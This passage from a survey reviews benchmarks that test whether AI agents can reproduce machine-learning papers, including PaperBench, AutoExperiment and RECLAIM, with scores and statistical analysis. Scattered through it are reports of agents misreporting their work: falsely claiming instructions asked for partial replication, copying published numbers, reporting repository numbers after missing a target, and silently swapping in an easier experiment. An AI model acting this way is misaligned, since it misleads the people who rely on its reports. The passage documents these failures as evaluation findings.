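For the human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who held or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. They made three independent attempts at each of four papers, working only on papers they felt confident about. Participants had one graphics card and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers where that attempt lasted 48 hours, people scored 41.4% and o1 26.6%.

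At first, o1 was ahead because it wrote a lot of code quickly. Its score barely moved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison favours people somewhat, since it takes the best of three human attempts but averages o1's runs. The rubric is also demanding, as even the best human attempts matched only about 9% of the results.

Because a full evaluation is expensive, Starace and colleagues also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run on the fresh machine and grades only the code items. On this variant, o1 with IterativeAgent scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark. Scores on the two versions are only weakly correlated.

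### Working out the method from prose

To reimplement a paper, an agent has to understand the method well enough to turn sentences and equations into a program. In early trials of PaperBench, some models didn't read the whole paper, so Starace and colleagues had to add a reminder to the prompt.

An agent that reads the paper carefully can still write the wrong program. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common failure in which the agent's code runs, passes basic checks and gives plausible numbers, but doesn't implement the paper. The agent may have used a generic training loop instead of the paper's algorithm, altered a term in the loss function or left out the metric that matters most.

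ReproAgent is a scaffold designed to prevent this. It extracts a list of requirements from the paper, each linked to its source passage, and assigns every requirement to a file before writing any code. Afterwards it checks each file against its requirements and repairs the ones that fail. Hu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without the list on the code-only variant, running each of the 20 papers once. The average score was 39.7% with the list and 25.6% without it.

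One of the papers proposes learning a separate mask for each image to reuse a trained image classifier on a new task. It compares the method with several named baselines and with versions that lack one component. Without the list, ReproAgent still wrote working code, but it left out those baselines and comparisons, and its score on the paper fell from 53.8% to 21.3%.

### Supplying what the authors left out

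Some of the information that an agent needs isn't in the paper at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, sort this unwritten knowledge into three types, which they take from the sociologist Harry Collins:

- *Relational* knowledge is what authors omit because they expect readers to know the work they build on. An agent can recover it from the code of the papers they cite.
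- *Somatic* knowledge is the practitioner's feel for what works, such as recognising from a training log that something is wrong. An agent can recover it by running its code and watching what happens.
- *Collective* knowledge consists of a field's shared habits, such as standard ways to prepare the data. An agent can recover it only by comparing many implementations.

Li and colleagues define all three relative to an agent. A detail is unwritten if that agent can't determine it from the paper but could with the extra material. The same paper would therefore have fewer unwritten details for a stronger model that already knows the field's habits.

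Their system, PaperRepro, has a step for each type. It picks the cited papers whose public code is most relevant and decides for each component whether to reuse their code, adapt it or write new code. It then repeatedly runs and repairs the result. Finally, it consults a list of common practices that it compiled earlier by reproducing groups of similar papers.

The test covered 40 recent papers on recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. For each paper, Li and colleagues compared the performance of the agent's code and the authors' code. The gap is the difference between the two scores divided by the larger one, so an agent that gets 0.72 where the authors' code gets 0.80 has a gap of 10%. Code that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%.

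All systems used Claude Opus 4.5. A basic agent loop had an average gap of about 80%, and OpenHands, a general-purpose coding scaffold, about 66%. The strongest competitor, a system called AutoReproduce that also borrows from cited papers, had 34.7%. PaperRepro had 10.0%. Li and colleagues then removed one part of PaperRepro at a time:

| Part removed | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
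| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Comparison with the code of cited papers | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Practices learned from groups of papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Selection of the relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Running the code and repairing it | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running and repairing the code mattered most, but it also makes the result harder to interpret. During repairs, the agent sees how far its numbers are from the published ones and keeps going until they are close. It could therefore get close to the published numbers by tuning its program, without finding the choices that the authors made. Ratings from human experts are some reassurance on this point. On average, they gave PaperRepro's code 8.5 out of 10 for its fidelity to the method, its settings and its completeness, and AutoReproduce's code 6.2.

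PaperRepro also relied heavily on existing code. In the recommendation and time-series tasks, more than 70% of the code in its first drafts was copied or adapted from the repositories of cited papers. Researchers work this way too, but it means the agent had much more to work with than the paper.

An agent cannot recover some of the details that a paper leaves out. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent reimplement four papers that apply machine learning to physical systems. Two of the papers used randomly drawn training points, but neither the points nor the random seeds were published, so the agent had to draw its own points. Another paper reported an equation for a simulated flow around a cylinder, but the simulation data were not released. The agent could confirm the form of that equation but not its exact coefficients.

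### Designing a codebase

An agent given only the paper has to decide how to divide the program into files, how the model, the data and the training loop fit together, and how a single script can run everything on a machine the agent has never used. An agent that reruns the paper's code starts from a repository that is already organized.

The agents tested in PaperBench in 2025 scored low on execution. Starace and colleagues concluded that models could write plenty of code but failed to integrate it, test it and get results from it. The agents' reproduce.sh scripts could run for up to 12 hours but finished in five and a half minutes on average, far too soon to have repeated many of the experiments.

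ReproAgent collects code from related repositories, such as those of cited papers, and uses it to fill in details and plan the structure of the new codebase. When Hu and colleagues switched this off, the average score on the code-only variant fell from 39.7% to 21.6%, a bigger drop than when they removed the list of requirements. The score fell most sharply, from 50.6% to 13.9%, on a paper about adapting image generators to new data. That paper explains its objectives but not how to lay out the files, connect the training steps or save intermediate models, and the agent handled these parts badly without examples.

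### Deciding which experiments matter

A PaperBench agent has to infer from the paper what its graders will look for, whereas CORE-Bench's questions specify which results to obtain. The PaperBench agent is told to set priorities and that it can earn partial credit, weighted by importance. It can skip experiments that appear only in an appendix, but not appendix details that the main experiments need.

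None of the agents that Starace and colleagues tested in 2025 planned sensibly for the limited time. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. Many justified stopping by falsely claiming that their instructions asked for only a partial replication. o1 did better with IterativeAgent partly because it could no longer quit.

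A newer agent kept working but still varied in what it chose to reproduce. Hans and Bilionis had their agent list each paper's claims as separate targets, and ran it from scratch three times on each paper. For two papers, the number of targets was the same in every run. For a third it was 8, 8 and 25, because one run split a single figure into its panels, and for the fourth it was 9, 9 and 15, because one run included claims from the appendix. Whether an agent reproduced all of a paper's claims therefore depends on how the agent counted them.

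### Checking the work without a reference

An agent that has written its own code must judge whether its result is right. As with the leaf paper's 82.1%, the agent can't tell from a mismatch with the published number what caused it. Even if the numbers match, the agent may have used a different method. Comparing the code with the text can also miss differences. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which even strong LLM judges found only 46.7% of the real discrepancies between papers and their code.

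Hans and Bilionis designed a workflow to make an agent's own checking more reliable. For each target, the agent first writes down an acceptance rule, such as the largest error it will tolerate. It must then record the run that produced its result, the passages that justify its implementation, the comparison with the paper, and the place where the result appears in its final report. A separate program marks a target as matched only if all of these records are present, and it rejects files copied from the paper. If the agent stops early, the workflow sends it a prepared message to continue.

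Hans and Bilionis gave the agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, access to a laptop and a university cluster but not to the papers' original code. Two of the four papers introduced physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. The third introduced SINDy, a method for finding the equations that govern a system from measurements of it. The fourth, which Bilionis co-wrote, combines physical laws with uncertain data. The 12 runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours each.

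In every run, the agent completed the whole workflow. It marked all 158 targets as matched, but it had set the acceptance rules itself. Hans and Bilionis therefore checked 13 numbers more strictly, such as the error of a solution or of an estimated coefficient. They set a threshold for each number, based on the accuracy that the original authors reported, and applied it to all three runs. Of the 39 results, 37 were within the threshold. The other two, which the agent had accepted, were a solution to the Schrödinger equation with an error of 4.8%, against a threshold of 1%, and a coefficient in the Navier–Stokes equations that was off by 16.4%, against a threshold of 10%.

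Results that passed the stricter check could still vary widely between runs. For one coefficient, the three runs had errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%, all within the 10% threshold. The agent's acceptance rules varied too. For one of the papers on physics-informed networks, the three runs used the same type of rule for only 5 of 11 claims. Some runs judged a claim by its numerical error where others looked for a general pattern.

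Across all 12 runs, the agent also discarded 25 earlier executions after finding that they had failed or relied on a wrong assumption. So it found and fixed some of its own mistakes, which the 2025 PaperBench agents rarely did for long.

The study is encouraging evidence about newer agents, but Hans and Bilionis didn't run the agent without their workflow, so they can't tell how much the workflow contributed. They also don't discuss contamination. SINDy dates from 2016 and the two papers on physics-informed networks from 2017, and many people have since published implementations of both methods. GPT-5.4 may have seen such code in training, and if so, it wasn't working from the paper alone.

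### Where the scores stand in late 2026

OpenAI has continued to use PaperBench to track whether its models could automate AI research. In the system card released with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI reported a higher score than for GPT-5.1. A month later, it reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had scored higher than all its earlier models. These scores cover the full benchmark, including execution, but both system cards show them only in a chart.

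They also aren't comparable with the averages from April 2025, because OpenAI now uses only the 10 papers that need less than 10 GB of outside data, runs the models at their highest reasoning setting and doesn't let them browse the web. The cards therefore show that scores have risen from one model to the next, but not how much they have risen since 21.0%.

*PaperBenchX* (2026) applies the same format, with its reproduce.sh script, clean rerun and hidden rubric, to other sciences that rely on their own simulation software. For machine learning papers, RECLAIM offers newer evidence on whether agents recover the published numbers with and without released code.

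For the code-only variant, published figures are easier to find. Hu and colleagues collected these scores, apart from the one for o1:

| System | Model | Code-only score |
|---|---|---|
| IterativeAgent (April 2025) | o1 | 43.4% |
| DeepCode | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% |
| ReproAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% |
| ReproAgent | Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% |

DeepCode, an earlier system for turning papers into code, scores about the same as ReproAgent, and each does better on 10 of the 20 papers. The choice of model matters much more, since ReproAgent scores 34 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with Gemini 3 Flash. Models stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.5 were available by the time ReproAgent appeared in August 2026, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

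The ReproAgent paper includes a misleading comparison. Hu and colleagues compare their 73.7% with 19.8% for BasicAgent and 16.2% for IterativeAgent, both with a Claude model, and present all three as code-only scores. But the two lower scores match the paper-by-paper results that Starace and colleagues published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the full benchmark. The apparent gain of more than 50 points therefore reflects a newer model and an easier test as well as a better scaffold.

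An agent with a code-only score of about 74% may replicate much less than three quarters of a paper. In the human baseline, the best attempts met 72.4% of the code requirements but scored only 41.4% on replication, because much of the code never ran successfully or didn't produce the published results.

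## What happens when only part of the code is removed?

A rerun task supplies all of a paper's code and a reimplementation task supplies none, so the two differ in many ways at once. Researchers who want a task in between use masking, which means deleting chosen functions from a working repository and having the agent write them again. A function is a named block of code that does one job and can be called by other parts of the program. In the leaf paper's repository, they might delete the function that turns the number of photographs of each species into a weight, and leave the data loading, model and training loop in place.

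### How AutoExperiment works

Kim and colleagues released AutoExperiment in June 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. They built it from four machine learning papers that other researchers had already replicated, and chose 85 functions in the four repositories to mask. The number of functions missing from a task, n, sets its difficulty. At n = 1 there are 85 tasks, one for each function.

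The agent receives the paper, the repository with some functions removed, and the command that runs the experiment. It has to write the missing functions, run the command and report the numbers. Kim and colleagues delete the results from the paper's text, which prevents agents from copying published numbers they couldn't compute, as Alizadeh and colleagues saw agents do.

The agent passes if every number is within 5% of what the original code produces. As in CORE-Bench, the target is the code's output, not the figure printed in the paper. A fixed band is simpler than CORE-Bench's prediction interval, but it can be lenient. If the original leaf script returns 84.2%, any accuracy from 80.0% to 88.4% passes. An agent that forgets the cap on the weights gets 82.1% and passes. An agent whose function gives every species the same weight also passes, with the ordinary classifier's 81.0%. Errors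 that move every result by 5% or less go undetected, so the pass rates could include some wrong functions.

### Why a second missing function costs so much

Kim and colleagues measured a best pass rate of 36.5% with one function missing, 9.6% with two, and close to zero with five. These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025.

Much of the fall is arithmetic, because the agent has to get every missing function right. Suppose it succeeds on any one function with probability p, and success on one has no bearing on success on another. It then passes a task with n missing functions with probability pⁿ. With p = 36.5%, this gives:

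| Functions missing | Expected pass rate if independent | Best observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 0.6% | Near zero |

When two functions are removed, the observed rate is a little below the prediction. This is to be expected, because an agent with only one function to write can check it against the working code around it. With two to write, it has less working code to learn from, and when a run goes wrong it has to find out which function is at fault.

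The gap is too small to confirm this, though. Kim and colleagues ran 94 tasks with two functions missing, so 9.6% means 9 passes, where independence would give 12 or 13. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, and the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 5% to 17%. The 36.5% is also an estimate, based on 31 passes in 85 tasks.

The prediction of 13.3% may also be too low, because two functions missing from the same task must come from the same repository, and some repositories are probably easier than others. If an agent got 60% of the functions right in half of the material and 13% in the other half, its average would still be 36.5%. But it would pass 36% of the pairs in the easy half and under 2% in the hard half, or about 19% overall. Compared with 19%, the observed 9.6% would be a clear sign that missing functions make each other harder. The overall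 averages don't show whether difficulty varies this way between repositories. Checking that would require separate pass rates for each of the four papers.

The result for five functions is even less informative about such interactions, since the expected pass rate is below 1% even if success on each function is independent. The result also doesn't suggest that newer models would fail. Under the same formula, an agent that got each function right 95% of the time would pass 77% of five-function tasks. Scoring a benchmark this way exaggerates differences between models, because scores stay close to zero until the success rate per function gets high, and then rise quickly.

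Kim and colleagues also found that agents that can run and debug their code can outperform models that work through a fixed sequence of steps. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is much higher than the chance of success in one. An agent that succeeds once in five tries can write the right functions, but without the published results it can't easily tell which try was correct. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest work on verifiers, tools that would pick out the correct attempt.

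### When the agent needs the paper

Kim and colleagues also ran agents without the paper. With one function missing, agents passed 34.1% of tasks without the paper and 35.3% with it, a difference of one task in 85.

This is probably because the surrounding code contains most of what the agent needs. In the leaf repository, the training script would still call the deleted function with the species counts and a cap of ten, then multiply the loss by the result. A competent programmer could write the function from that call alone. The paper doesn't mention the cap, so in this case the code is a better guide to the method.

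With four functions missing, agents without the paper failed every task. If the leaf repository also loses the functions that apply the weights, read the settings and compare the two classifiers, little in the remaining code shows that the authors treated rare species differently, so the agent has to learn this from the paper. An AutoExperiment task with one function removed therefore mostly tests whether an agent can read code, but somewhere between one and four missing functions it starts to test whether the agent can read the paper.

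The evidence for the second half of that claim is weaker. Agents that had the paper already passed fewer than one task in ten with two functions missing, so their pass rate had little room to fall with four missing. The first half could also be explained by memory, since the models may have seen the four repositories in training and recalled single missing functions. But memory should also have helped with four missing functions, and agents without the paper passed none of those tasks.

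A different benchmark points the same way. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SciReplicate-Bench*, removed one function at a time from the code of 36 papers on natural language processing, for a total of 100 tasks. They always gave the model the passage of the paper that describes the algorithm, and the function's signature, meaning its name, inputs and outputs. They then varied what else it could consult. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models they tested, scored as follows:

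| What else the model could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The rest of the paper and the papers it cites | 5% |
| The repository, web search and a tool for running code | 32% |
| All of these | 39% |

Access to the rest of the paper made no difference alone, but it added seven points once the model had the repository. The code tools account for most of the gain, partly because they let the model test what it wrote. Averaged over all models, about 80% of the functions written without tools had errors that Xiang and colleagues class as syntax errors, compared with 25% when both sets of tools were available. Most of the remaining errors came from misusing other parts of the repository. So a model writing a missing function has to work out how it connects to the rest of the program, and the paper helps little with that.

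The paper can also be incomplete. Xiang and colleagues compared every algorithm's description with its code and noted what the description omitted or got wrong, such as a batch size, a guard against division by zero or the way to split the data. Adding these notes to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 22% to 47%. Two smaller models gained only four or five points, so missing details were a much smaller obstacle for them.

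### Testing one function at a time

Masking makes grading easier than in PaperBench because the researchers still have the original function. They can use unit tests, which check whether the agent's version returns the same outputs as the original on sample inputs. Xiang and colleagues removed all randomness from the code, wrote ten test cases per task, and counted a task as solved only if every case matched.

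*LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly removed functions from the code of 23 language-modeling papers, creating 28 tasks with about three test cases each. Agents received the paper, the repository and a description of the missing function. An LLM judge also compared each new function with the original, and human experts graded the same functions. Of GPT-4.1's 28 functions, 12 passed the unit tests, while the experts considered 9 completely correct and the judge only 2. Yan and colleagues explain that there is often more than one right way to write a function, and that the judge tended to mark down code that didn't resemble the original. Unit tests don't have that bias, but three test cases can miss an error that appears only on unusual inputs.

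The study also compares a single prompt with a full agent. For the single prompt, the researchers extracted the paper's text and the relevant code from other files and gave both to the model. The agent, which used the OpenHands scaffold, had to find this material itself. All three models did worse as agents. The best score was 42.9% (12 of 28 tasks) with a single prompt and 35.7% (10 tasks) with OpenHands. The difference is small, but finding the right material in a repository is part of the difficulty. Among the agents' errors, 43.1% came from a shallow grasp of the problem, such as applying the general idea of an algorithm without its stopping rule, 27.6% from fragile code, and 13.8% from failing to find something defined in another file.

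ResearchCodeBench is the largest of these function-level benchmarks, with 212 tasks based on new machine learning methods. According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), the best model solved 37.3% of them, and 58.6% of the errors were semantic, meaning that the code ran but did the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues described the same failure in whole codebases, so giving a model the surrounding code doesn't prevent it.

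The May 2026 survey still lists 37.3% on ResearchCodeBench and 39% on SciReplicate-Bench as the best results. Current agents would almost certainly score higher on both. In the same period, CORE-Bench scores rose so much that its creators declared it solved, and code-only scores on PaperBench also rose steeply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which set the SciReplicate-Bench record, is several generations old.

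### Starter code without the paper

Researchers can also hide the paper and show the agent most of its code. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in 461 tasks built from 51 papers presented at NeurIPS and ICLR in 2024. The agent receives a research question, a short description of the method and the paper's repository. The repository lacks the scripts that would answer the question, and files such as the README that would explain how to run them. For the leaf paper, the question might be whether giving rare species extra weight improves accuracy. The agent would have to decide which classifiers to compare and what to hold constant, write and run the comparison, and state a conclusion.

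A monitor first checks the agent's log and rejects any attempt in which the agent opened the paper, recovered the deleted files from the repository's history or made up data. An LLM judge then grades the design, code and conclusion against the original experiment, and a separate program runs the code in a clean container.

The most successful agent, OpenHands with o3-mini, got 18% of the design criteria, 20% of the code requirements and 21% of the conclusions right. But it got all three right in only 1.4% of tasks. Of the 420 tasks that Kon and colleagues checked by execution, only two (0.5%) had all three right and code that ran. As in AutoExperiment, requiring everything to be right at once reduces modest scores on each part to almost nothing. The agents sometimes earned partial credit without doing the work, since OpenHands often gave plausible answers without running the experiment.

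The 0.5% doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the paper, because Kon and colleagues didn't run the agents with the paper for comparison and also removed other help. Each agent had at most 40 minutes. Many had trouble with missing libraries, including PyTorch, or with model files that weren't where the script expected them. Agents face the same problems in CORE-Bench's Hard tasks, but here they also had to design the experiment.

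ResearchGym withholds even more. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers chosen for oral or spotlight presentations at leading conferences, kept each repository's data, evaluation code and baselines, and removed the proposed method. The agent doesn't know what the paper proposed, so it has to invent a method that beats the baselines instead of reproducing the paper. An agent running GPT-5 beat the baselines in 1 of 15 evaluations.

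The benchmarks compare as follows:

| Benchmark | What the researchers withhold | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoExperiment | One or more functions, and the paper's results | 36.5% with one function missing, 9.6% with two |
| LMR-Bench | One or more functions | 42.9% |
| SciReplicate-Bench | One function | 39% |
| ResearchCodeBench | Part of the method's code | 37.3% |
| EXP-Bench | The paper, the README and the scripts for one experiment | 0.5% |
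| ResearchGym | The method, in both code and description | 1 of 15 evaluations |

The best scores on the four benchmarks that remove functions from the code are similar, partly by coincidence. The benchmarks use different papers, tests and models, and a pass requires a correct experimental result in AutoExperiment but a correct function in LMR-Bench and SciReplicate-Bench.

### What a repository with holes still supplies

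Kim and colleagues describe AutoExperiment as a scale from partial reproduction to full replication. The amount of code the agent has to write changes along this scale, but other differences between the two kinds of task do not. However many functions are missing, the agent still has a repository that someone else designed. The code is already divided into files, the data has a place in the program, and the calls to a missing function show what it must accept and return. The repository may also include the paper's baselines. The agent also has a sandbox to run the experiment in and the exact command that starts it.

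An agent working on a PaperBench task has to create and organize a codebase from nothing, and the agents of 2025 did much worse at this than at writing individual pieces of code. No AutoExperiment task requires this, so an agent could fill every hole in that benchmark and still be unable to do it.

These gaps also differ from the ones that authors leave. Researchers who mask a repository delete a few functions from code they know works. Authors more often leave out a whole component, such as the trained weights or all of the code. Salunkhe and colleagues group the papers in RECLAIM by which of these components are available.

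## How far does success fall when the authors released no code?

RECLAIM (Salunkhe and colleagues, September 2026) gives an agent the same tools, rules and grader whether or not the paper came with code. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released everything, but no agent reproduced more than 15% of the papers without code. The two groups contain different papers, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to the missing code.

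### One set of rules for both tasks

The benchmark has 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, divided into three tiers by what the authors released.

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent must do | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | Run the released code and weights | 34 |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | 33 |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | Write the method from the paper | 33 |

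The Run and Retrain tiers are rerun tasks, and the Reimplement tier is a reimplementation task. Papers without code are the rarest of the three kinds at the conference, but Salunkhe and colleagues made the tiers equal in size to measure each success rate with the same precision. A classifier agent sorted the papers, and people then looked at the evidence behind each decision. A second model also searched the web for code when a paper seemed to have none.

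The team fixed one target for each paper before any agent ran. The target is the result of the cheapest experiment in the paper that still supports its central claim. For 62 papers, the agent has to match a number, within the paper's stated tolerance if there is one and within 5% otherwise. Under the 5% rule, any result from 75.4% to 83.4% would match SharpZO's 79.42%. Most of the other targets require the agent to beat a baseline or pass a threshold. The agent is given the target number but has to work out the exact configuration behind it from the paper.

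The agent also has to set up its own environment. It starts in a container with Python and compilers but without PyTorch, the library that most machine learning code uses. It receives 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours, depending on how much the team thinks the experiment needs. An H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100 graphics card. The agent decides how to use these hours, including how many cards to run and for how long.

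Since the agent knows the target, a matching number in its report proves little. Salunkhe and colleagues used an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which treats the report as unverified. The judge traces each number to the command that produced it, checks that the agent ran the right experiment, and can recompute the result from saved outputs. It scores the run from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a reproduction. Serious violations, such as reporting a number copied from the paper, reduce the score to zero, which happened in 53 of the 400 runs.

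The judge never repeats the experiment, whereas PaperBench's graders run the agent's script on a fresh machine. A RECLAIM agent can also edit its own logs, and no program checks whether it has. To test the judge, three people graded the runs without seeing its scores, one person per run. Measured against their grades, the judge's F1 score for identifying reproductions was 0.82. The agents' own verdicts were much less reliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions but the judge found only 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and the judge found 27.

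### What the agents reproduced

Salunkhe and colleagues ran four models once on each paper, using the same simple scaffold. Three have downloadable weights, and the fourth is Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 23% |
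| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 10% |
| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) | 73 of 400 (18%) |

The often-quoted success rates of 41%, 27% and 15% are those of the best agent in each tier, and that agent changes between tiers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 41% to 12%.

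With so few papers in each tier, chance could account for some of these differences. A standard check is the two-proportion test, which divides the difference between two success rates by the amount of variation to expect if the true rates were equal:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of papers in each group, and p is the combined success rate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of 34 Run papers and 4 of 33 Reimplement papers, or 18 of 67 in total, so p is 26.9%. The rates differ by 29.1 percentage points, and the expected variation is 10.8 points, so z is about 2.7. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time.

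The same agent succeeded on 14 of 34 Run papers and 9 of 33 Retrain papers, a difference of 13.9 percentage points with a standard error of 11.6. If the true success rates were equal, a difference at least that large would occur nearly a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't show that the rates differ between the first two tiers.

The evidence that missing code matters is weaker for the other three agents. All of them did worst on Reimplement papers, but the same test on their Run and Reimplement results gives a z of only 0.4 to 1.2. For all four agents together, the success rate fell from 23% to 10%. That drop is less certain than it looks, because the comparison counts each paper four times and a paper that one agent fails on is likely to be one the others fail on too.

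Missing weights had no clear effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on Run papers than on Retrain papers, but the other three did slightly worse on them. One likely reason is that the two tiers overlap in practice. SharpZO is a Run paper because the pretrained model it adapts is public, but an agent still has to do the adaptation, which takes about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Some Retrain papers need almost no computing. In one, the target is the bias of a statistical estimator, so there was no large model to release.

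The agents differed more in how close they came to reproducing a paper than in how often they fully reproduced one. The judge gives a 6 or 7 when the agent ran the right kind of experiment but missed the target or departed from the protocol. On the 33 Retrain papers, Muse Spark 1.2 scored at least a 6 on 23 and fully reproduced 9, while MiniMax-M2.7 scored at least a 6 on 9 and fully reproduced 5.

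### How failures differ without code

A language model read the record of each run and chose one main cause of failure, leaving 28 runs without a label. The most informative causes were distributed as follows:

| Main cause | Code released (268 runs) | No code released (132 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 61 (23%) | 15 (11%) |
| Wrote the method without checking it against the paper | 25 (9%) | 38 (29%) |
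| Ran a different experiment from the target | 22 (8%) | 24 (18%) |
| Measured the wrong weights, data or test set | 27 (10%) | 11 (8%) |
| Never launched the experiment | 3 (1%) | 10 (8%) |
| Reported a number found in the authors' files | 9 (3%) | 0 |

The most common failure without released code was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper. In one run, MiniMax-M2.7 was implementing a paper that reports 65.9% accuracy for its method and 61.4% for a simpler baseline. The agent's version of the baseline reached only 54.2%, so something was already wrong before it added the new method. The agent noted the figures but kept building on that version, and its best result for the full method was 40.8%.

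Most papers report a baseline next to the main result, which an agent can use to test its data loading and training loop with little compute. An agent reimplementing the leaf paper could first check that its ordinary classifier gets about 81.0%. If it gets 74%, it is too early to add the species weights. Salunkhe and colleagues found that when agents in successful runs had to rebuild part of a method, they checked that part against a figure in the paper before spending their compute.

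Without code, agents also ran the wrong experiment more often. One Reimplement paper compares several ways of finding circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a different comparison from the target because it would be "the cleanest to implement", and reported that result instead. It made this choice in its sixth round of work, before writing any code. Agents have less reason to make such a substitution when code is released, because the code usually contains the intended experiment.

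Released files cause problems too. In the Run tier, 18 of 136 runs measured something other than the target, such as a different set of weights or a different part of the data. Seven papers came with a model description or settings file that didn't match the paper. An agent that trusted the file over the paper could run the released code correctly and still measure the wrong thing. In 9 other runs, the agent missed the target with its own result and reported a passing number from the repository instead. The judge checks for this, but a grader who looked only at the final answer would have accepted the number.

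Software problems occurred whether or not code was released. Some packages have no ready-made version for the test machines' type of processor. In the Run tier, this accounted for five of the eight runs that MiniMax-M2.7 lost to installation problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran into the same problem and once built the missing package from source. On a Reimplement paper about robots, it trained on data from a released conversion tool that two incompatible libraries had silently broken, and it discovered the fault only in round 233 of a possible 300.

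Comparing the two stronger agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, with the two weaker ones suggests which failures better models might avoid. The stronger pair wrote a method without checking it in 20 runs, compared with 43 for the weaker pair. But they measured the wrong weights or data 21 times, compared with 17. They also ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance 53 times, compared with 23, because they more often got as far as a result.

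### The authors' entry point and the unused compute

Salunkhe and colleagues found that 58 of the 73 successful runs started from the authors' own entry point, the script or command that launches their experiment, as did 160 of the 299 labeled failures. The 13 successes on Reimplement papers had no such script to run, so the 58 must be among the other 60 successes.

Many of the failures were on papers without code. Excluding those, between 77% and 89% of the labeled failures also started from the authors' entry-point script. Using that script when it exists seems close to necessary for success, but far from enough.

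The agents used 1,888 of their 10,208 available H100-hours, or 18.5%, and failed runs used 29% of their grants on average. This is partly by design, because the grants are generous. The team estimates that running every target experiment once would take about 45% of the total, so the agents used around two fifths of the compute the experiments needed.

The shortfall in compute use was largest on the papers that needed the most compute. The 12 papers with a 96-hour grant needed about 56% of it by the same estimates, but the agents used 6.2%, and only one of the 48 runs on these papers succeeded. More compute alone would therefore not have helped much. The agents usually stopped for other reasons, as the PaperBench agents of 2025 did when they ended their work early. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers that need more compute are also more complicated, because they more often require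 a full training run rather than only an evaluation.

### How much of the fall is due to the missing code?

The tiers contain different papers, so they may differ in more than the code. Authors who release no code may also describe their methods less carefully, or work in fields where any reproduction is difficult. RECLAIM can't separate these differences from the effect of the code.

Reimplement targets need more compute, about 19 H100-hours on average compared with about 4 for Run targets. Eight of the twelve papers with a 96-hour grant are in the Reimplement tier and none are in the Run tier. Agents almost never succeeded on these twelve papers, which lowers the Reimplement rate. Leaving them out raises the rate for all four agents together from 10% to 12% or 13%, depending on which tier the one success came from. That is still only a little more than half the Run rate of 23%, so these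 papers explain only a small part of the fall.

A cleaner test would hide the Run papers' code and have the same agents try to reach the same targets again. Any fall in success would then come from the missing code. AutoExperiment does something similar on a small scale, but it never removes the whole codebase.

Another limitation is that Salunkhe and colleagues didn't reproduce the 100 results themselves, so they can't tell whether a miss reflects an agent's mistake, different hardware, an unlucky random seed or an error in the paper. This matters most for the 76 runs that carried out the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance, 61 of which were on papers with released code. If many of those 61 were near misses caused by chance or hardware, RECLAIM understates how well agents do with code, and the true gap between papers with and without code is wider.

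Memory could have the opposite effect, because the agents' models are all newer than the papers and may have been trained on the released code. That would inflate the Run and Retrain rates.

Each agent also had only one attempt per paper, and the judge makes mistakes. If the judge and the human graders found about the same number of reproductions, an F1 score of 0.82 would mean that they disagreed on roughly 13 of the 73 reproductions the judge counted. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash had actually reproduced 12 Run papers instead of 14, and 5 Reimplement papers instead of 4, z for the main comparison would fall from 2.7 to 1.9, just below the usual threshold for significance.

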